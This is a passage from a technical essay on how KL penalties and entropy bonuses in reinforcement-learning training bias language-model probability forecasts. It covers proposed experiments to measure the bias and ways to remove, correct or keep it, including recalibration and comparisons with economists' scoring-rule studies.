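A model that reports 55 percent on most questions may have too little information to distinguish them. Thinking Machines reports that gpt-oss-120b gained 7 points when trained with Mantic's research and tools but only 3 without them. Even after training, the version without them scored lower than the other version had before training. Levy found a similar limit when training on market prices with short news summaries. Models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters all ended at about the same score, which suggests that the summaries, not the models, limited the score.

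A poorly informed model can still be calibrated, so calibration distinguishes it from a model that hedges. More evidence should also move the poorly informed model's forecasts, whereas the hedging model's forecasts will still be less extreme than the new evidence supports.

### A test with known probabilities

An experiment on simulated events with known probabilities could separate most of these causes. Bereket and Leskovec's simulation is a good starting point. They assigned 10,000 questions to 20 categories, each with its own probability between 0 and 1, and drew the outcomes at random. In place of a language model, they used a table of adjustable probabilities for writing each number from 0.01 to 0.99. Training the table takes very little computing power, so one could train it hundreds of times before repeating the test with a real language model.

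The simulation also needs a reference model whose average report m is wrong in known ways, and the errors should not depend on the true probability q. If the reference model always reported a value halfway between 50 percent and q, a pull toward its reports would look exactly like hedging. It is better to make m too high for some categories and too low for others with the same q.

After training, one would sample each model many times per category and fit

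average report = a + b · q + c · m

When the reference reports form a bell curve, the formula for the KL pull predicts a = 0, b = 1 − w and c = w, so the second coefficient, c, estimates the reference weight. The table shows an invented example with four kinds of event and three possible trained models.

| True probability (q) | Reference average (m) | Pull toward the reference | Hedging toward 50% | Overconfidence |
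|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40% | 32% | 34% | 20% |
| 30% | 60% | 35% | 34% | 20% |
| 70% | 40% | 63% | 66% | 80% |
| 70% | 60% | 68% | 66% | 80% |
| **Coefficient on q (b)** | | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.50 |
| **Coefficient on m (c)** | | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| **Constant (a), in points** | | −0.5 | 10 | −25 |

In the column for the KL pull, raising the reference average by 20 points with q fixed raises the report by 3 points in one case and 5 in the other, an average of 4, so c is 4/20, or 0.20. Raising q by 40 points raises the report by 31 and 33 points, an average of 32, so b is 32/40, or 0.80. The reports differ slightly from the formula's predictions of 32, 36, 64 and 68 percent, as real measurements would.

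Only the coefficient on the reference average, m, distinguishes this model from the one that hedges toward 50 percent. A regression on q alone gives a coefficient of 0.80 and a constant of 9.5 points, almost the same as for the hedging model, so it would lead to the wrong conclusion.

Repeating the training at several values of β would test the formula for the reference weight, which rearranges to

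w/(1 − w) = β/(2s²)

A plot of c/(1 − c) against β should therefore be a straight line through zero. At a spread of 0.10, it should rise from 0.05 at β = 0.001 to 0.25 at 0.005 and 1 at 0.02, which correspond to weights of 5, 20 and 50 percent. A run with β = 0 would show how much of the pull comes from stopping early, and longer runs should reduce that part. Because w depends on the spread, the categories should either all have the same spread or be fitted separately when their spreads differ.

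Researchers could resolve the confound in Turtel and colleagues' comparison by turning the σ division on and off, both with and without a KL penalty. Any change in the runs without a penalty must come from the division. When there is a penalty, researchers could also adjust β to keep the penalty's strength relative to the score roughly constant. Several random seeds per setting would show how much of the result is noise.

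The test could be small. Suppose the reference average varies by 10 points independently of q, and training leaves random errors of 5 points in the reports. With 100 categories, the standard error of c is about 0.05, so a weight of 20 percent would be easy to detect. With 400 categories, the standard error is about 0.025.

For real events q is unknown, but one can still regress the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, on the trained model's average report and the reference model's average. If the beliefs are calibrated and the reports match them, the coefficients should be 1 and 0. If the reports are instead pulled toward the reference average with weight w, the coefficients should be 1/(1 − w) and −w/(1 − w), or 1.25 and −0.25 at a weight of 20 percent. The second coefficient is negative because the belief is further from the reference average than the report is.

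Other researchers could try this, because Turtel and colleagues have published their test questions, news headlines, outcomes and model forecasts, and their starting model is openly available. With 1,265 questions, and a reference average that varies by 10 points among questions with the same report, the standard error would be about 0.12, so a coefficient of −0.25 would be only about two standard errors from zero. Random errors in the trained model's reports would also push the coefficient upward, which could hide a real pull. Useful information that the reference model used but the trained model had lost could have the same effect.

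## Removing the bias, correcting it, or keeping it

### Setting the coefficients to zero

When β and α are zero, the objective is the score alone, which is highest when the report equals the belief. The trainer then needs other ways to keep responses readable.

In training ALPHABET, Ye and colleagues deducted up to one point of reward when an answer was not valid JSON, contained something other than numbers, or listed probabilities that didn't add up to roughly 1. They also clipped the updates, so that one batch of samples stopped pushing a token's probability further once it had risen by 28 percent or fallen by 20 percent. Clipping limits how fast the model changes but does not affect which forecast maximizes the objective. Almost all of ALPHABET's forecasts were still valid. Turtel and colleagues kept both penalties and still needed a filter for gibberish. The teams used different models,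 so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a forecaster can stay readable without a KL penalty.

A fixed score for unusable answers also serves part of the penalty's purpose. Turtel and colleagues describe a soft version that scores a missing forecast −0.25 instead of −1. A model that reports its belief q earns −q(1 − q) on average, which is never below −0.25, so it gains nothing by leaving the number out. But a model whose reports scatter around its belief can gain by leaving it out. For example, if its belief is 50 percent and its reports have a standard deviation of 10 points, its average score is −0.26, slightly worse than the −0.25 for giving no number.

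Setting α to zero can also slow learning, because when all the sampled forecasts for a question are identical, so are their rewards, and GRPO gets no training signal from that question. Neither change removes the pull that remains when a run stops early.

### Lowering the coefficients during training

A trainer can instead start with a penalty and reduce it as training goes on. The table gives reference weights from the idealized model of training used earlier, for a report spread of 0.10 and total training of ηT = 1,000.

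| KL coefficient | Reference weight at the end |
|---|---|
| 0.005 throughout | 20% |
| 0.005, then zero for the last tenth | 14% |
| Lowered steadily from 0.005 to zero | 8% |
| 0.005, then zero for the second half | 7% |
| Zero throughout | 5% |

Switching the penalty off just before the end achieves little, because the model needs time to move away from the reference model. That training takes a lot of compute. A 120-step ALPHABET run took about 62 hours on 136 GPUs. Switching the penalty off late in training also removes its protection when the model has already moved furthest from its starting point. Resetting the reference model weakens the penalty's pull in a similar way.

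Xiao and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy for the bias in preference training, where a long run with a small β exaggerates the majority's choice. For forecasts scored with the Brier reward, stopping early strengthens the bias toward the reference model, because training has had less time to move them away from it.

### Freeing only the final number

The KL penalty is the sum of a term for the reasoning and a term for the number that follows it. If the software computes the penalty token by token, the trainer can remove the second term by setting the penalty to zero on the final number's tokens. For any given reasoning, the best report is then the model's belief. No forecasting team appears to have published a test of this.

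The KL penalty still keeps the model's reasoning close to the reference model's. Suppose a model believes a probability is 85 percent, but could run a search that would show it to be either 95 or 75 percent, with equal chance. Searching raises the expected Brier reward by 0.01. If the reference model runs this search 20 percent of the time and β is 0.005, the best penalized policy runs it 65 percent of the time (calculated), while the best unpenalized policy always runs it. In the other 35 percent of cases, the penalized model honestly reports its less informed belief of 85 percent.

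If the model does no searching, the exemption can let the reported forecast disagree with the reasoning that precedes it. Once the model is free to report its belief, every line of reasoning leads to the same expected score, so the penalty keeps the reasoning unchanged. The reasoning might support "about 65 percent" while the model reports "0.85". A real network may be unable to report its belief this way, because it uses the written reasoning to work out the number. Singh and colleagues took a related approach by blocking updates to the reasoning, but they did so to protect it from noise.

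Another option keeps the penalty on the number and cancels only the part that refers to the reference model. For the number written after a given piece of reasoning, the penalty term splits as before:

−β · KL = β · (entropy of the number) + β · (average of ln ref(number))

Adding −β · ln ref(number) to the reward removes the last term. The entropy term stays, so the best policy is a bell curve centered on the belief, with variance β/2. In the iPhone example with β = 0.005, the average report returns from 81 to 85 percent, and individual reports scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5 points. The loss in expected Brier reward falls only from 0.0036 to 0.0025. All of the remaining loss comes from scatter, and averaging several forecasts would remove most of it. The scatter also gives GRPO different numbers to compare.

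The correction is dangerous if the KL penalty it is meant to cancel is missing. As described earlier, some software estimates that penalty in a way that has no effect on average, so the added term only rewards numbers that the reference model rarely writes. In the same example, the best report would then be 92 percent. If the reference model's spread were below 5 points, the best report would be at one end of the scale (both results are calculated).

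Xiao and colleagues' entropy-only objective applies this correction to the whole response. It produced unreadable text, so they restricted it to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeded a threshold. In the Llama-2-7B runs with β = 1, the lowest threshold, which applied the objective to the most text, gave a perplexity of 10.7, against 4.8 with the ordinary penalty. The highest threshold gave 5.1 and matched the reward model's preferences slightly better than the lowest. Someone training a forecaster has a narrower problem, because a format check is enough to prevent unreadable output when the output is a short number.

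### Inverting the shift

If the model is already trained, the trainer can try to calculate the belief from the report. For a directly scored probability under the Brier reward with an entropy bonus, the earlier formula rearranges to

q = p + (α/2) · logit p

If α = 0.1 and the model reports 82.3 percent, the logit is ln(0.823/0.177), or 1.54. Multiplying by α/2, or 0.05, gives 0.077, and adding that to 0.823 gives a belief of 90 percent. With a KL penalty, the correction is (β/2) · (logit p − logit p₀), so the trainer must also run the reference model on the question to get its probability, p₀.

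The formula applies to the reward "correct minus stated probability", which Antunes and colleagues describe, because that reward has the Brier gradient on yes-or-no questions. The calculation must use the effective coefficient, which includes the correction for group size described earlier. With four samples, a separate entropy bonus of 0.1 acts like 0.133, so a report of 82.3 percent corresponds to a belief of 92.5 percent, not the 90 percent that the uncorrected coefficient would give.

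Inverting the formula also magnifies errors. Near 82 percent, a one-point error in the report becomes a 1.3-point error in the inferred belief. A report of 92 percent would imply a belief of 104 percent, which is impossible, so either training did not reach the optimum or α is wrong. The formula also removes only the shift that the bonus caused. Gan and colleagues used neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus, and their calibration error still ranged from 0.064 to 0.093 across three random seeds.

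Written forecasts are harder to invert, because the pull depends on what the reference model would have answered to that particular question. In the bell-curve model,

q = (average report − w · m)/(1 − w)

With a reference weight w of 20 percent, an average report of 81 percent implies a belief of 85 percent if the reference average m is 65 percent, but 77.5 percent if m is 95 percent. The trainer therefore has to sample both the trained model and the reference model several times on every question to estimate their averages. The weight also varies with the spread of the reference model's reports, so using a single value of w will overcorrect some questions and undercorrect others.

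A different calculation does not need the bell curve. Let L(p) be ln[π(p)/ref(p)], the logarithm of how much likelier training made the number p. At the optimum, L(p) equals −(p − q)²/β plus a constant, so any two numbers p₁ and p₂ are enough to find the belief:

q = (p₁ + p₂)/2 + β · [L(p₁) − L(p₂)]/[2(p₁ − p₂)]

In the two-answer model, training quadrupled the share of "0.85" and cut the share of "0.65" to a quarter of what it was, so the two values of L are 1.39 and −1.39. With β = 0.0144, the formula gives 0.75 + 0.10, or 85 percent. The 0.10 term is proportional to β, so if the effective β were half as large, the same proportions would imply 80 percent. For a model that reasons before answering, estimating how often each number appears also takes many samples.

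### What recalibration can repair

Ordinary recalibration does not require these formulas. The trainer collects forecasts on resolved questions that were not used in training, fits a curve from reported probability to observed frequency, and uses the curve to adjust later forecasts. If an entropy bonus moved every belief of 90 percent to 82.3, the events given 82.3 percent will happen 90 percent of the time, and the curve will map 82.3 back to 90 even if the trainer doesn't know α. Measuring one point on the curve with a standard error of two percentage points takes about 400 resolved forecasts near 80 percent, although fitting a simple curve to all the forecasts at once requires fewer per point.

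A recalibration curve that uses only the reported probability cannot correct a bias that differs between questions. Suppose the model's beliefs are calibrated, and half its reports of 81 percent come from beliefs of 85 percent and half from beliefs of 77.5 percent. The events will happen 81.25 percent of the time, so the curve will barely change the reports. The calibration plot will look nearly perfect, but each forecast will still be about four points from the belief and lose about 0.0014 in expected Brier reward. Recalibration also cannot make up for evidence the model never searched for.

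Giving the calibrator the reference model's average as a second input would let it separate the two groups of 81 percent forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* describes a more flexible calibrator, which reads the text of the question and is not limited to a rising curve with two parameters. It outperformed fine-tuning a model for forecasting. Such a calibrator could learn, for example, that forecasts about lawsuits tend to be three points too high. It needs enough resolved questions of each kind, and it may adjust forecasts wrongly when new questions differ from the ones it was fitted on.

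### How economists corrected people's reports

Economists met a similar problem when they paid people according to proper scores. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give an example in which an analyst earns 100 · [1 − (report − outcome)²] and believes that a project has a 75 percent chance of success. An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50 percent pays 75 either way, so an analyst who dislikes risk enough will prefer it.

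Theo Offerman and colleagues showed how to correct biased probability reports in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* (2009). They first asked people to report on events whose probabilities were known, which gave a curve from true probability to report. They then used the curve in reverse to infer people's beliefs about other events from their reports. Among 93 participants, 15.3 percent of the reports were exactly 50 percent, when only 5 percent should have been.

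In *Is the quadratic scoring rule behaviorally incentive compatible?*, Sonnemans and Offerman (2001) applied this inversion in an earlier experiment. Participants reported probabilities, then chose among 21 gambles with the same payoffs as the score. If someone chose the gamble for a 70 percent report when the true chance was 80 percent, the researchers corrected that person's earlier 70 percent reports to 80. When someone made the same choice for several probabilities, they used the middle of the range. The same ambiguity arises when a language model writes "0.75" for every belief between 73 and 77 percent.

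Risk aversion and an entropy bonus both move reports toward 50 percent, but for different reasons. A risk-averse person cares about how much the payment varies with the outcome. The entropy bonus depends only on the model's own probabilities, not on the outcome. The resulting curves differ too. For payments between 0 and 1 and the exponential utility function that Liu and Saona use, with risk aversion θ, setting the slope of expected utility to zero gives

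logit q = logit p + θ · (2p − 1)

The table compares this with a directly scored probability under the Brier reward (all calculated).

| Belief | Risk-averse person, θ = 1 | Entropy bonus, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 68% | 71% |
| 90% | 82% | 82% |
| 99% | 97% | 89% |
| 100% | 100% | 89% |

A risk-averse person who is certain of an outcome faces no risk and reports 100 percent, whereas the entropy bonus distorts a model's report most when the model is certain. Larger rewards also move the two reports in opposite directions. Doubling the payments increases the risk and lowers the person's report for a 75 percent belief from 68 to 64 percent. Doubling the score in training weakens the entropy bonus relative to the score and raises the model's report for the same belief from 71 to 73 percent.

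The economists' method works for the entropy bonus, because the same curve maps beliefs to reports on every question, but it does not work for a KL penalty. A model might report the odds of dice rolls perfectly because the reference model already knew them, and we could not infer from this how far the penalty pulls its reports about elections. Unlike economists, who cannot set a person's risk aversion to zero, a trainer can also remove the bias by setting the bonus or penalty to zero.

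Experiments with people give reason not to assume that the bias predicted by theory is the important one. Sonnemans and Offerman found that 79 percent of corrected reports were within five points of the original, and that the average report moved only from 60.8 to 60.3 percent. Trautmann and van de Kuilen (2015), in *Belief elicitation*, found that correcting for risk aversion brought people's probabilities closer to adding up to 100 percent, but that asking people without rewarding accuracy was as accurate as any of five incentive schemes.

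A scoring rule designed to remove the bias did not guarantee honest reports either. The binarized scoring rule pays in chances of winning a fixed prize, which in theory makes risk aversion irrelevant. In *Belief Elicitation*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2020) tested it on probabilities participants already knew. When participants had full information about the incentives, error rates exceeded 40 percent, and only 15 percent of participants consistently told the truth.

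### When the pull reduces error

Training can't recover a model's belief from only a few outcomes, though the case for removing the pull assumes that it can. Suppose a model trains on 20 questions of one kind and has a calibrated belief of 70 percent on each. On average 14 of the events happen, but 12 or 16 would not be surprising, and training pushes the reports toward the observed frequency. The reference model's forecast doesn't depend on those 20 outcomes, so mixing it in can cancel some of their noise.

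Let V be the variance of the estimate that the model learns from outcomes, and let b be the reference model's error. If the learned estimate is right on average and the final report gives the reference a weight of w, the expected squared distance from the belief is

(1 − w)² · V + w² · b²

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives −2(1 − w)V + 2wb² = 0, so the best weight is

w = V/(V + b²)

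For 20 outcomes, V = 0.7 · 0.3/20 = 0.0105. With a reference error of 10 points, b² is 0.01 and the best weight is 51 percent. The typical error is about 7 points, compared with about 10 for either estimate alone. The next table gives the best weight for other cases, again with a belief of 70 percent.

| Outcomes | Reference error of 3 points | 10 points | 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92% | 51% | 21% |
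| 100 | 70% | 17% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 0.2% | 0.05% |

This defence of the pull holds when questions of a given kind are rare and the reference model is accurate. It fails for an error that affects the whole training set, such as a general habit of hedging, because thousands of outcomes provide evidence about it. With 10,000 outcomes and a reference error of 10 points, giving the reference model a weight of 20 percent raises the typical error from 0.5 to 2 points. Whether the pull helps therefore depends on how many outcomes provide evidence about a particular error, which may be far fewer or far more than the number of questions on one topic.

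The same result has a Bayesian form. With the logarithmic score and β = 1/n, where n is the number of observed outcomes, the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by the likelihood of those outcomes. This is Bayes' rule with the reference model as the prior. The statistically best penalty therefore shrinks as the data grow.

Under the Brier reward, setting β/(β + 2s²) equal to the best weight gives

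β = 2s² · V/b²

If the spread and the reference error are both 10 points, the best β is 0.021 for 20 outcomes and 0.0004 for 1,000. The common setting of 0.005 would be right for about 84 outcomes. Trainers instead choose β by raising it until the text stops degenerating. The value they reach depends on the learning rate, the length of the responses and the model. None of these appears in the formula for the best β, so the two values would match only by chance.

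Even a well-chosen β would suit only some questions, because the KL penalty pulls hardest where the reference model's answers have a narrow spread, whether or not those answers are accurate. Early stopping may work better. A kind of question that appears ten times as often gets roughly ten times as many updates, so the pull toward the starting model weakens as outcomes accumulate.

Trainers can also reduce noise without relying on the reference model. Singh and colleagues replaced single results with win rates from similar past situations. Ye and colleagues had their model forecast each of 1,028 events on several dates, which produced 3,965 training tasks. The Brier score improved to 0.626, from 0.668 with one date per event. Forecasts of the same event share an outcome, so the extra tasks do not add independent evidence about how often events happen.

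A trainer who still wants the benefit of the reference model can mix its forecasts with the trained model's after training, choosing the weight that scores best on held-out outcomes. This requires running both models, but the trainer can then exempt the final number from the KL penalty and set β for the text alone. The weight can also differ between kinds of question.
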